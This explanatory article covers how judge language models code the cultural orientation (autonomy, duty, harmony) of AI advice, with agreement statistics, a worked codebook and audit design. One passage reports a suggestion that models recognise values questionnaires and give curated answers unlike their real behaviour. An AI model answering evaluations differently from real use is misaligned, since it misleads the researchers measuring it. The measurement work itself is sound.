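# Language Models as Coders of Cultural Orientation in Advice

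## What is measured when a language model codes the orientation of advice?

Coding the cultural orientation of advice means reading a reply to someone's personal problem and recording whether it gives priority to the person's own wishes, an obligation to others, or peace within the group. Researchers do this to find out whose values AI systems pass on in advice about careers, marriages and parents. There can be thousands of replies, so researchers often use a second language model to code them.

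Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked three AI systems what an eldest child should do about a possible job abroad that would transform their future. The parents are ageing and need regular support, the younger siblings cannot manage alone, and the wider family thinks the eldest should stay. The parents say they will be fine, but they are visibly struggling.

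Three invented replies show how far apart the answers can lie.

- Autonomy-focused: "Take the job. Your parents have told you they will be fine, and you have a duty to your own future too. Send money, ring every week, and don't let other people's expectations choose your life for you."
- Duty-focused: "Stay. You are the eldest, your parents can't cope without regular help, and your brothers and sisters can't give it. A career can wait a few years. Your parents can't."
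- Harmony-focused: "Don't answer the employer yet. Get everyone round one table, your parents included, and look for a plan they can all live with, maybe a later start or shared care, so that nobody ends up bitter."

Invented replies are easy to sort, but a reply that recommends taking the job only once the family has agreed who will look after the parents could reasonably be given either of two labels. The choice depends on the coder and the instructions.

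The generator model writes the advice. Jeripity Venkata's audit used three, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all current in early 2026. The judge model reads the advice and assigns it an orientation label, such as "duty-focused", or an orientation score. The audit's two judge models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, assigned scores from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The codebook is the set of written instructions a coder follows to choose a label or score. A human coder does the same job as a judge model, using the same codebook.

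### From human coders to judge models

Content analysis, in which people sort texts into categories and count the results, developed with the mass newspaper in the early twentieth century, long before language models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) follows the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff in defining the goal of content analysis as "replicable and valid inferences from texts" to the contexts in which people use them. Replicable means that another coder with the same instructions would assign the same labels, and valid means that the labels track the concept the researcher had in mind.

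These two aims conflict. A researcher could label a reply duty-focused whenever it contains the word "duty". Anyone applying that rule would get the same labels, but it would misclassify the first of the three replies above and miss the second. A rule that asks the coder to weigh the whole reply gets closer to the concept but leaves more to the coder's judgment. Krippendorff holds, as do Nakamura and colleagues, that texts have no qualities independent of a reader, so two careful people can read the same passage differently without either being mistaken.

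A codebook leaves the model less room to apply its own definitions. The template that Nakamura and colleagues used for 14 political science tasks has seven parts: a role for the coder, the topic, a description of the data, definitions of the categories, rules for classifying, the wording of the labels, and instructions to reason step by step. The judge prompt in Jeripity Venkata's audit is far shorter. It assigns the role of a cultural values researcher, names the user's country, supplies the reply, asks for four scores, and sets the two ends and the middle of the scale in a single line. It does not define "collectivist", which is a large omission because the scores then depend on the model's own interpretation of the term.

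The first reason to have a model do the coding is volume. The number of replies in an audit of advice multiplies with each factor varied. Even Jeripity Venkata's small audit, with ten dilemmas, three generator models and 28 combinations of country and wording, produced 840 replies. Human coders can face a far larger task. One dataset in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) records 115 features of ritual in 567 ethnographic excerpts, which required about 65,000 decisions, nearly all made by a single expert.

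Language models also cost far less than human coders. For *Quantitative datasets of societal value, technology and policy for human-water system modelling*, trained coders needed an average of 12 to 24 months per dataset, including validation. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) put the cost of the same kind of work at roughly one to five dollars per 50,000 posts for the ten best-performing low-cost models. Those posts were about 80 words long and the prompt was deliberately brief. Long replies and a proper codebook would raise the cost, though nowhere near the wages of a coding team.

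Repeatability, the fact that anyone can in principle rerun the same judge with the same prompt on the same replies and check the result, is the weakest of the three reasons. Haman points out that labels can shift between runs and with small changes of wording, and that providers routinely update or withdraw their models. He therefore defines the coder as one specific model version together with its prompt and sampling settings. *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) measured consistency in a related task, inductive coding, where coders build the categories from the material instead of receiving them. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance, GPT-5.4 was somewhat more consistent with itself (0.76) than the human coders were with one another (0.68).

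Consistent coding is of little value if the judge misreads the advice. A judge that reads every mention of a family meeting as a sign of autonomy will do so on each run. Goodall and colleagues warn that treating model output as neutral measurement hides the assumptions built into it. That mistake is more tempting when the judge's results are very repeatable.

### The reply, the questionnaire and the user

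An orientation label describes a text. Researchers use separate measures for what the generator model "values" and for what its users value, though the three are easily confused.

Researchers measure a model's reported values by giving it a questionnaire made for people, a task that involves no advice. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) used the revised Portrait Value Questionnaire, whose 57 items each describe a fictional person, such as someone who finds it important to take care of people close to them. The model rates on a six-point scale how much that person resembles the persona it has formed.

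Two studies suggest that the values a language model appears to hold depend partly on how they are measured. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions and a list of the values behind each action. The models first chose an action in each dilemma, and the researchers inferred from these choices which values each model ranked highest. The models then wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments per dilemma in order of preference, and the researchers ranked the values again by how early each one appeared. The two rankings correlated only weakly. However, the models were small open ones of 7 to 9 billion parameters and are now several generations old. GPT-4o identified the values in the long answers, so some of the mismatch may reflect coding error rather than inconsistency in the models. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize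 LLM Behavior* (2025) compared questionnaire profiles with the probabilities that the models gave to value-laden responses to real user queries. It similarly found that the questionnaires did not reliably characterise behaviour in realistic interactions.

Jeripity Venkata suggests that the gap may arise because a model can recognise a values questionnaire and produce a curated answer, whereas a plea for help with ageing parents looks like any other request. Whether or not this explanation is right, a survey score is a poor substitute for reading the advice.

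Users' values are a separate matter and have to be measured by asking users. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) used the same Portrait Value Questionnaire as its main outcome measure, and reported that interacting with language models temporarily shifted participants' priorities toward personal focus. Participants also wrote advice, which the researchers analysed separately from the questionnaire. This separation is right because the label on a reply does not depend on what the user wants to hear. An eldest child in Lagos may want to be told "take the job", and one in Berlin may want permission to stay, but the reply gets the same label either way. Jeripity Venkata compares the scores for advice with national averages from the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey, and states that the findings concern model behaviour, not the preferences of real users.

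### How much agreement is agreement?

The simplest way to compare a human coder's labels with a judge model's is raw agreement, the share of replies that both label the same way. Its weakness is that two coders who assigned labels without reading the replies would still match some of the time, and the more one label dominates, the more often they would match.

Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction for this, is

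κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. The top of the fraction is how far the coders got beyond chance. The bottom is how far they could have got. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. To find pₑ, imagine that each coder draws labels at random but in the same proportions as before.

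Suppose the judge and a human each label 80% of the replies autonomy-focused, 10% duty-focused and 10% harmony-focused, and they agree on 74% of them. If they assigned labels independently at those rates, they would both choose autonomy with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, both choose duty with probability 0.01, and both choose harmony with probability 0.01. The agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is therefore 0.66, and kappa is (0.74 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) = 0.08 / 0.34, or about 0.24.

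| | Judge: autonomy | Judge: duty | Judge: harmony | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: autonomy | 68 | 6 | 6 | 80 |
| Human: duty | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Human: harmony | 6 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

The judge identified three of the ten replies that the human labeled duty-focused. A judge that labeled every reply "autonomy" without reading it would have agreed with the human on 80% of replies, higher than the actual judge's 74%, but its kappa would be zero.

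*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) recommends thinking about kappa in terms of disagreement, which helps here. The two coders disagree on 26% of replies, about three quarters of the 34% expected by chance. The paper also shows that "chance" can be defined in more than one way. If random coders picked each of the three labels with equal probability, pₑ would be one third, and the same hundred replies would give a kappa of 0.61 instead of 0.24. For advice that leans heavily one way, the version based on the coders' actual proportions seems better, since it gives no credit for guessing the common label. A study that reports kappa without saying which version it used leaves out important information.

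Low kappa values alongside high raw agreement are common, a pattern known as the kappa paradox. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) describes it for rare diseases. It also occurs when people code texts. In one of Goodall and colleagues' datasets, the two human coders agreed on 89% of decisions, but their mean kappa was 0.57. Geijer and colleagues conclude that kappa values from different studies do not compare well because they depend so heavily on the mix of labels.

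Krippendorff's alpha follows the same logic, as one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, but it estimates chance from all the coders' labels pooled together. In the worked case it also comes to 0.24. It has the advantage of accepting any number of coders and allowing for texts that some of them skipped. On a scale, it can also treat a 1 against a 5 as a worse disagreement than a 2 against a 3. Nakamura and colleagues used it for their three human coders, and one of their tasks shows how much the instructions matter. When asked whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics, the three coders reached an alpha of about 0.27. With a clearer codebook, they reached 0.64 on the same texts. That is a large gain for a codebook revision, though some of it may come from practice, since the coders had seen the texts before.

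Geijer and colleagues note that alpha cannot distinguish a systematic lean from random errors. Correlation does not detect a constant lean at all, because it measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not their level. If a judge scores every reply one point more individualist than a human does, the correlation is 1 even though the two never agree. An audit that subtracts a survey average from the judge's average would include that one point in its main result.

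### Two questions for any set of labels

Nakamura and colleagues see three possibilities when a judge and a human coder disagree: the model is wrong, the human is wrong, or the text and the codebook allow both readings. A high kappa with one group of coders doesn't show which of these would explain disagreements with another group. Suppose people who grew up with different ideas of family read the family-meeting reply differently, one group as harmony and the other as a polite way of leaving. A judge that matches the first group will then mislabel the reply according to the second. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) makes a related point in its title, that human consensus is not ground truth.

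The direction of a judge's errors can matter more than their number. In the table above, the judge got most of the duty-focused and harmony-focused replies wrong, but its totals match the human's exactly because the errors cancelled out. A study that reported only the share of autonomy-focused advice would have been right by luck. The judge that labels every reply "autonomy" agrees with the human more often, but it puts that share at 100% instead of 80%. The direction of the errors depends on how the judge codes a reply when neither the text nor the codebook settles the label.

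## What do autonomy, duty and harmony mean as labels for advice?

The number of replies a codebook leaves unsettled depends largely on how it defines the three labels. Psychologists and anthropologists used these labels in research on people to describe how they reason about right and wrong, how they see themselves and what whole societies value. The labels fit advice less neatly than readers might expect from such familiar words.

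### Where the labels come from

For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists treated autonomy as the goal of moral growth. In Lawrence Kohlberg's theory, people first reason from fear of punishment and hope of reward, then from the expectations of their community, and may later reason from principles they have worked out for themselves. By that standard, someone who says "I must stay because I am the eldest" has reached only the second of these three levels.

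The anthropologist Richard Shweder thought that other kinds of moral reasoning deserved equal standing. With Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller, he compared people in the Chicago neighbourhood of Hyde Park with people in the Indian temple town of Bhubaneswar. They asked about acts that broke local rules in Bhubaneswar but meant little in Chicago, such as a widow eating fish or an eldest son having his hair cut the day after his father's death. Shweder later distinguished three "ethics". The ethic of autonomy treats people as individuals with needs, desires and rights. The ethic of community treats them as members of families and other groups, with duties attached to their roles. The ethic of divinity treats them as spiritual beings who should keep close to what is sacred.

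The autonomy label comes from the ethic of autonomy but is narrower. Jensen and McKenzie, in *The Moral Reasoning of U.S. Evangelical and Mainline Protestant Children*, count the interests and well-being of other individuals as autonomy reasons, along with the speaker's own. By their definition, "stay, because your mother is in pain" gives an autonomy reason, though hardly anyone sorting advice would call it autonomy-focused.

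Duty and harmony both fall under Shweder's ethic of community. *Cultural Alternatives to Moral Development*, an open textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges, lists duty, hierarchy and interdependence together under that ethic. The three-label scheme therefore splits community in two and omits divinity. The split is useful because duty and harmony can conflict. An eldest son who confronts his brothers about their unpaid share of their parents' rent takes the family's obligations seriously but starts a quarrel. Omitting divinity is harder to defend, since a coder must label "Honour your parents, because God commands it" as duty or leave it unlabelled.

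The duty label draws most clearly on Joan Miller's later research. *A Cultural Psychology of Agency*, an overview of that research programme, reports that Americans tend to treat helping and caring for others as a personal choice, whereas Indians tend to treat it as a duty that comes with a role. The role is the important part for a coder, because it can create an obligation without a promise or a favour to return, as when an eldest child is obliged simply by being the eldest.

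Research on India also shows why the word "choice" is a poor sign of autonomy. Savani, Markus and Conner (2008), in *Let your preference be your guide*, note that people in South Asia often make choices and value doing so. They suggest that choosing *according to one's own preferences* may matter less to Indians' sense of agency than to North Americans'. An adviser can tell someone to choose and mean that they should choose what is right for the family. The autonomy label should therefore depend on whether the reply treats the person's own wishes as the deciding reason, not on how often it mentions choosing.

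In 1991 Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama introduced the distinction between independent and interdependent selves. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which Markus co-wrote, describes people with an independent model of the self as seeing themselves as unique and separate from others, and their actions as driven mostly by their own goals and feelings. People with an interdependent model see themselves as connected to others, and their sense of self depends on working out what others think and adjusting to it. That adjustment is close to what harmony means in advice. But these people may feel obligations just as strongly, so the distinction helps a coder separate autonomy from the other two labels, but not duty from harmony.

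The psychologist Shalom Schwartz used "harmony" to mean fitting peacefully into the world as it is, which includes protecting nature. It is one of seven value orientations on which he compared societies, and he contrasted it with mastery, the drive to change and exploit the world. He also contrasted hierarchy with egalitarianism, and two kinds of autonomy, intellectual and emotional, with embeddedness, meaning that people find their place through the group and its traditions. Advice to keep the peace at a family dinner is closer to Schwartz's embeddedness than to his harmony, so a researcher who checked the share of harmony-focused advice against a country's Schwartz harmony score would be comparing two different things.

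### The nearest tested codebook

No published study appears to have validated a codebook with exactly these three labels for advice. The closest tested equivalent is Lene Jensen's manual for Shweder's three ethics. Jensen and McKenzie applied it to interviews with 120 children, adolescents and adults from two Presbyterian churches in the United States, one evangelical and one mainline. Each participant discussed one moral experience of their own and five public issues, such as divorce and the physical punishment of children.

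The manual defines each ethic and divides the three into 44 types of reason (15 for autonomy, 13 for community and 16 for divinity), each with a definition and examples. Coders label each reason separately, so one answer can be coded under all three ethics. The transcripts ran to 3,840 pages and yielded 1,817 reasons. Two coders independently coded a random 20% of the interviews and reached a kappa of 0.84 on the three ethics. The researchers reported 80% raw agreement on the 44 types.

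The kappa of 0.84 is not a reliable guide to agreement on the three advice labels, because it measures agreement on the ethic, and Jensen's manual lists duty to others and social harmony as two types within the ethic of community. A coder who confused them would still have chosen the right ethic, so the kappa would not drop. The 80% figure includes such confusions but doesn't separate them from other confusions among the types.

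Unlike coders of advice, the interviewers could also ask follow-up questions. When a participant called something harmful, the interviewer could ask what kind of harm it was and who suffered it. A coder reading "talk to your parents first" can't ask the generator model why it gave that advice.

Counting reasons works for an interview about morality but is risky for advice, which has to reach a recommendation. For example, a model might reply, "The pay is good, you would learn a lot and you'd love the city. But your parents can't manage without you, so stay." This reply gives three reasons about the user's own interests and one about an obligation, so a simple count would label it autonomy-focused. But it recommends staying, because the obligation outweighs the other three reasons.

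The interviews also indicate what the scheme loses by leaving out divinity. On public issues, the evangelical adults gave an average of 1.19 divinity reasons per issue, compared with 0.68 for autonomy and 1.50 for community, so divinity made up about a third of their reasons. Mainline adults averaged 0.20 divinity reasons per issue. Coding advice for religious users may require a fourth label, or at least a note each time a coder files a religious reason under duty.

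### Style of advice and orientation of advice

How people give advice also varies between cultures, and it is easy to mistake an adviser's style for the values behind the advice. Research on Americans, Chinese and Indians has distinguished autonomous, contingent and direct advice. In the ordinary sense of these words, an autonomous adviser leaves the decision to the person asking, a contingent adviser makes the recommendation depend on circumstances, and a direct adviser tells the person what to do.

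*Advice to Advice Givers Revised* (Wang, 2019) compared the same three groups earlier and found a similar pattern. Participants answered open-ended questions about short scenarios. Chinese and American participants both tended to advise indirectly, but with different strategies, while Indians tended to state their true opinions. This would fit the three styles if the two indirect strategies are handing the decision back and making the advice conditional. Wang's abstract gives no sample sizes, so it is weak evidence by itself.

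The three styles only partly match the three labels. Advice in any style can express any of the orientations, as these invented replies about the job abroad show.

| Style | Autonomy-focused | Duty-focused | Harmony-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | "It's up to you. Go with what you want." | "Only you can decide, but ask yourself what you owe them as the eldest." | "It's up to you. I'd look for the choice that leaves you all on good terms." |
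| Contingent | "If this is the career you want, take the job." | "If nobody else can look after your parents, stay." | "If the family can accept it, go." |
| Direct | "Take the job. It's your life." | "Stay. You're the eldest and they need you." | "Don't go yet. It would split the family." |

An adviser's style and the value the advice appeals to overlap most when the style is autonomous, since an adviser who hands the decision back has already given the user's judgment some weight. With other styles, the two may not match at all. A coder who treats a blunt instruction as a sign of duty will mislabel "Take the job. It's your life," which is phrased as an order but appeals to autonomy. If the coder treats "it's up to you" as decisive, a generator model that adds the phrase to everything will look more autonomy-focused than it is. It is safest to record style in a separate column.

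Style still matters to the person who receives the advice. Goyal and Savani (2026), in *What to Consider Before Giving Advice on a Global Team*, warn that American, Chinese and Indian employees can interpret the same guidance very differently and lose trust because of it. In *When Should Advice Be Given*, 572 people in the United States and 540 in mainland China responded to a scenario in which a friend advised them. Both groups judged the advice better when the friend had first offered emotional support and then asked about and analysed the problem. A sympathetic opening can therefore make the same recommendation more welcome without changing what it prioritises.

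Whether people follow advice is also a separate measure from the values the advice expresses. In *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, Chinese participants relied on advice more than German participants did, mainly because they more often averaged their own judgment with the adviser's.

### A working codebook

The codebook below defines each label by the consideration that decides the recommendation when several conflict. A coder can find it by asking which change in the facts would reverse the recommendation. For example, advice about a job is autonomy-focused if it would change because the user no longer wanted the job, duty-focused if it would change because a brother moved home to look after the parents, and harmony-focused if it would change because the family stopped minding. The coder has to answer from the text of the reply, without guessing what a typical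 adviser would think.

| | Autonomy-focused | Duty-focused | Harmony-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | The person's own wishes, goals or well-being settle the matter. | An obligation to others settles the matter, often one that comes with a role, a promise or a debt. | The state of the relationships settles the matter: whether people agree, avoid open conflict and stay close. |
| Inclusion rule | The reply recommends what the person wants or would benefit from, even if others object. | The reply recommends meeting the obligation, even if the person would rather do something else. | The reply recommends delaying, changing or giving up an option to keep relationships smooth. |
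| Exclusion rule | The reply calls it the person's choice but then recommends something on other grounds. | The reply mentions an obligation only to dismiss it, or speaks only of a duty to oneself. | The reply uses tact or a family talk only to carry out a decision reached on other grounds. |
| Borderline example | "It's the career you want, so take it, and ring your parents every week." Autonomy-focused: the calls soften the choice without changing it. | "Your sister depends on you until she finishes school. Go after that." Duty-focused: the obligation sets the date. | "You've earned this, so go, but break the news gently so nobody feels abandoned." Autonomy-focused: harmony affects only how the person tells the family. |

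Coders also need a fourth code, "no dominant orientation", for replies that recommend nothing or give no reason. Without it, they have to invent a reason on the adviser's behalf.

A cautious coder can use the fourth code to avoid every difficult reply. A pilot on a few dozen replies would show how often coders use it and whether they use it on the same replies.

### Hard cases

Advice such as "It is your decision, but talk to your parents first" is probably the most common difficulty for coders. The codebook labels it autonomy-focused because, read literally, it leaves the decision with the user even if the parents object. The label changes to harmony-focused if the advice is "Talk to them first, and don't go until they are at peace with it", because the parents' acceptance then decides the matter. "Talk to your parents first, because they know what their care costs" is still autonomy-focused,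 since the parents supply information. "Talk to them first, because you owe them that" is also autonomy-focused, but with duty as a secondary consideration, because the user has a duty to consult the parents but not to obey them.

Some readers will take the short version as a polite way of saying "ask permission", and people's backgrounds may affect which reading seems natural. A rule in the codebook can get coders to agree on the literal reading, but it can't ensure that every user would read the advice that way. A study that applies the rule should print it beside the results.

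Harmony can also serve personal success. "Stay on good terms with your father, because you'll need his money for the business" recommends harmony for the sake of the user's own plans. Under the reversal test, this advice is autonomy-focused, because the reason for it would disappear if the father had no money. Jensen's manual similarly counts the pursuit of reward as an autonomy reason. If the reply recommends staying on good terms without giving a further purpose, the coder should label it harmony-focused and not infer a hidden motive.

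A speaker may still choose reasons to suit the audience. Jensen and McKenzie mention earlier research in which evangelicals used more autonomy reasoning about abortion than about other public issues, perhaps to appeal to a wider American public. A generator model might likewise tell an ambitious user that family peace will help their career. A coder sees only the reply, so the label describes the reasons given there.

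An act can still count as duty when the user wants to do it. In the research on satisfaction in *A Cultural Psychology of Agency*, Americans associated more satisfaction with acting autonomously than with meeting social expectations, but Indians associated high satisfaction with both. A rule that reserved "duty" for reluctant acts would therefore label much willingly performed duty as autonomy, and it would do so more often for advice written with Indian users in mind.

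The label has to depend on the reason the reply gives. "You've told me that caring for them is what you want, so stay" is autonomy-focused because it bases the advice on the person's wish. "Stay. It's your place as the eldest, and you'll be glad you did" is duty-focused because its main reason is the person's place as the eldest, and the promise that they'll be glad is secondary.

"Stay, because your mother is in pain" mentions neither a role nor a wish. Under the codebook above, this reply is duty-focused if it treats the mother's need as a claim that comes before the user's plans. Another researcher could reasonably add a separate label for care. Either way, researchers should write down the decision before coding starts, since a dilemma about ageing parents will produce many such replies.

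A reply that lists options without ranking them, such as "You could take the job and send money, ask for a later start, or stay for a year," belongs under "no dominant orientation" because it doesn't prioritize the user's wishes over the parents' needs. Some may label it "autonomy" because it leaves the choice to the user, but that is a matter of style. How such replies are labeled can change a study's main result.

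Suppose 100 replies include 40 that are clearly autonomy-focused, 15 duty-focused, 15 harmony-focused and 30 unranked lists. If coders count the lists as autonomy, the autonomy share is 70%. If they give the lists their own code, the share is 40%. If the researcher then leaves the lists out of the total, it is 40 out of 70, or 57%. All three figures come from the same replies, so a reported share is not very informative unless the study explains how it treated lists.

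If a reply lists several options and all of them involve leaving, it has in effect recommended leaving. The coder should then look for a reason, as with any other recommendation.

### One label, several labels or separate scales

Under the codebook, coders give each reply one dominant label. The shares therefore add up to 100% and a simple kappa can be calculated, but whatever came second is lost. For the reply that recommends taking the job only once the family has agreed on the parents' care, the label reflects either the user's ambition or the family's agreement, whichever the coder judged decisive, and omits the other.

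Coders can instead tick every orientation that the reply gives real weight to. Suppose that 60 of 100 replies appeal only to the user's wishes, 10 only to duty and 10 only to harmony, while 20 appeal to both the user's wishes and harmony, with harmony deciding. If coders record only the dominant orientation, autonomy gets 60%, duty 10% and harmony 30%. If they tick every orientation that applies, autonomy gets 80%, duty 10% and harmony 30%, which adds up to 120%. It would be correct to say that 60% of the replies put the user's wishes first and that 80% gave them weight, but a careless writer could easily swap the two figures.

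Agreement is also harder to define when coders can tick several labels. If one coder ticks autonomy and harmony and another ticks only harmony, they are neither in full agreement nor in full disagreement. The Jaccard index handles this by dividing the number of labels the two coders share by the number that either of them used:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here they share one label out of two, so J is 1/2. Identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0. Krippendorff's alpha can use 1 − J as its measure of disagreement, which gives partial credit while correcting for chance. Calculating kappa separately for each label is simpler and shows which label has low agreement, which is likely to be more useful for duty and harmony.

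Separate scales also record how strongly each orientation features, for instance from 0 (absent) to 4 (decisive). They suit studies of small shifts, such as whether advice becomes slightly more duty-focused when a user mentions a religious upbringing. However, the codebook has to define the difference between a 2 and a 3 for each orientation, or coders will use their own definitions. With five levels on three scales, there are also 125 possible scores for one reply.

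Separate scales for autonomy, duty and harmony record differences that a single scale from collectivist to individualist, like the one in Jeripity Venkata's audit, can miss. On a single scale, a reply that balances a strong wish to leave against a strong obligation to stay may get a 3, and so may a bland reply that mentions neither. "Stay, you're the eldest" and "get everyone round one table" would both fall towards the collectivist end, so the score can't separate duty from harmony.

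For most audits of advice, the sensible compromise is to have coders tick every orientation that matters in the advice and then mark the dominant one. This takes little more time than assigning a single label and keeps the information needed to revisit borderline cases. A study with a small budget could record only the dominant label, since the question is usually whose values come first.

### Do the labels turn cultures into types?

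The main objection to the scheme is that it encourages people to think of autonomy as American, duty as Indian and harmony as Chinese. Some of the literature also encourages this. *Content and Style of Advice in Iran and Canada*, for example, describes people in individualistic cultures as loosely attached to others and motivated by self-gratification and personal gain. It presents Americans as the classic case, though few Americans would say this describes their family life.

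Critics of the contrast between individualist and collectivist societies argue that the differences are neither large nor systematic, and that no single orientation describes a whole society. There is good evidence of variation within countries. Jensen interviewed 80 religiously liberal and conservative adults in India and the United States and found that liberals in both countries used more autonomy reasoning than conservatives. Indian and American liberals showed few differences from each other, as did Indian and American conservatives. Maricopa Community Colleges cite research that links autonomy reasoning to higher socioeconomic status as well as to living in the United States. Ge and colleagues point out that some regions of China are more independent than others.

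People across cultures also have more in common than the types imply. *Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends* (2025) found that self-reliance was the most common preference across the cultures studied. This preference was weaker where people saw themselves in terms of their relationships, but the difference was one of degree.

The usual reply to the objection is that the label describes a text, not a people, so calling a piece of advice duty-focused makes no claim about Indians or Americans. This is true of the labelling itself. Labelling texts also has an advantage over using national scores, because a researcher can find all three orientations in advice written for one country, or even for one user.

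The defence weakens once researchers interpret the labels. Researchers who compare advice with a national average have to assume that the average is some guide to what suits the user. The types can also return during coding if coders know where the user lives and fill gaps in the reply with expectations about that place. If a coder labels "talk to your parents first" as harmony for a user in Lagos and as autonomy for a user in Berlin, the label depends on the country instead of the advice. Hiding the country from coders reduces this risk, but it sometimes removes context they need, such as what a local custom requires.

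## How does a judge model turn thousands of replies into labels?

Coding advice with a judge model takes seven steps. Researchers choose dilemmas, have the generator models answer them, remove clues about who asked and who answered, give the judge a codebook, specify the format of its answer, repeat the coding or add judges, and combine the labels. Early mistakes are the hardest to repair because the judge can only code the replies it receives.

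### Choosing dilemmas and generating replies

The dilemmas determine which labels can appear. For *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2024) prepared 50 requests for advice on each of five cultural dimensions from the work of the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. In one request, the user can protect their immunocompromised family by taking a medicine that gives the user constant nausea and migraines. Taking the medicine counts as the collectivist choice and refusing it as the individualist one. The request ends with an instruction to choose a side and not to offer both.

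"Take the medicine, your family depends on you" would be duty-focused. But neither option is about keeping the peace, and the ban on offering both sides rules out the compromises that harmony-focused advice often recommends. Something like harmony comes up in another request, about whether quarrelling children should compete or negotiate for toys, but the researchers use it to measure a different dimension, motivation towards achievement and success. Their design can show how often a model picks the collectivist option, but not how often it favours duty over harmony.

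A study of all three labels needs dilemmas in which each label conflicts with each of the others. The eldest child's job abroad mainly sets wishes against duty. One benchmark question sets wishes against harmony, with a choice between competing with several coworkers for a promotion and holding back to protect the working relationships. The eldest son's dispute with his brothers over their parents' rent would be suitable for setting duty against harmony.

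The promotion question is one of 900 open questions that Karinshak, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-GLOBE*, put to eight American and Chinese models. The questions cover nine dimensions from GLOBE, a survey of 17,370 people in 62 societies. The researchers wrote ten questions per dimension and had GPT-4 write the other ninety. GPT-4 was also one of the eight models that answered and one of the four that scored the answers. If it has a skewed idea of collectivism, that could affect the questions, the answers and the scores, and the results would not reveal it. Human authors also bring their own slant. Kharchenko and colleagues note that the researcher who created their prompts is a second-generation immigrant student at an American university, and that this background may have shaped the prompts.

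Many of the LLM-GLOBE questions also require the model to decide what it would do as a professor, a manager or an employee. These decisions may differ from the advice it would give a user.

Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. Karinshak and colleagues set it to 1.0, so answers to the same question could vary. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used the same 900 questions to test models trained for the study on survey-based data about national values. It set the temperature to 0, which makes a model give much the same answer each time. If a model at ordinary settings would tell the eldest child to leave in 60% of replies and to stay in 40%, a study at temperature 0 would probably record only "leave". A study that took a single reply at 1.0 might record either. Collecting ten replies per dilemma, at the settings that ordinary users get, would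 show the split.

Length limits can also distort labels by cutting replies short. Karinshak and colleagues asked for explanations of under 100 words but capped answers at 100 tokens, the word fragments that models process. In English, 100 tokens is roughly 75 words, so a reply close to the word limit could lose its last quarter. In advice, the recommendation often comes at the end.

### Removing clues about the user and the model

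Hiding the user's country from the judge can be difficult. In their persona prompts, Kharchenko and colleagues told each model to imagine that it was "proudly and thoroughly" from a given country, and the replies often revealed which one. Cohere's Command R+ opened answers with "As a proud Japanese citizen" and wrote some of its French replies in a mock accent. Most of Llama 3's replies in the Russian persona contained the word "comrade".

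Replacing country names with a placeholder would catch the first of these clues but not the others. Deleting whole sentences would remove too much. In one reply, Command R+ recommended an open-plan office because it would be more harmonious and fit traditional Japanese values. Cutting that sentence would remove the reason, which the judge has to code, but masking only the word "Japanese" would keep it.

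Researchers can test the masking by having a person or a model guess each user's country from the cleaned replies. Guesses no better than chance suggest that the masking worked. If the guesses beat chance, the masking may have missed some clues, or the advice itself may differ between countries. Agarwal and colleagues ran a similar test to confirm that national differences had survived in their training data. A simple classifier identified the right country out of five 78% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

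It's easier to keep the clues out of the replies in the first place. In one of their comparison conditions, Agarwal and colleagues told the generator model the user's country and instructed it not to mention the country. This wording also fits advice better than the persona prompt, because the model advises someone from Japan instead of pretending to be Japanese.

The language of a reply is another clue, but translating replies before coding has its own risks. The judge usually also needs the dilemma, with the same details masked, because a reply like "Yes, I would" can't be coded without the question. Researchers should also remove the generator model's name and any phrase in which the model identifies itself.

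### The codebook and the form of the answer

Karinshak and colleagues gave their judges a rubric for each dimension, with a scale from 1 to 7 and a list of traits for each end. The rubric for performance orientation, the degree to which a society rewards achievement, lists 38 traits. Valuing loyalty and belonging counts towards the low end, and so does seeing merit pay as a threat to harmony. The score therefore can't separate duty from harmony, and neither can a single scale from collectivist to individualist.

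The traits also describe societies, such as those that "pay particular attention to age in promotional decisions", but few replies about a family quarrel mention promotions. The judge therefore has to label a reply by whether it resembles such a society, which encourages stereotyping. A codebook for advice should instead describe features of the replies themselves.

Another problem is that the scale mixes the direction of the advice with how one-sided it is. A 1 means that the answer strongly favours the low end, a 3 that it leans slightly that way while acknowledging the strengths of the other side, and a 4 that it shows no preference. A reply that praises the job abroad but firmly recommends staying could therefore score close to one that barely takes a side.

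The form of the judge's answer needs as much care as the codebook. Karinshak and colleagues told their judges to return a whole number and no comments. Software can read that easily, but a researcher who doubts a score can't see what it was based on. Kharchenko and colleagues describe their requests in detail, but their written method doesn't explain how they matched each reply to an option. The match isn't always straightforward. In a sample reply to the Italian version of the toy dilemma, Llama 3 recommended "la discussione" (discussion), when the options were to compete or negotiate. A human reader would count this as negotiating, but a program that searched for the two verbs would find neither.

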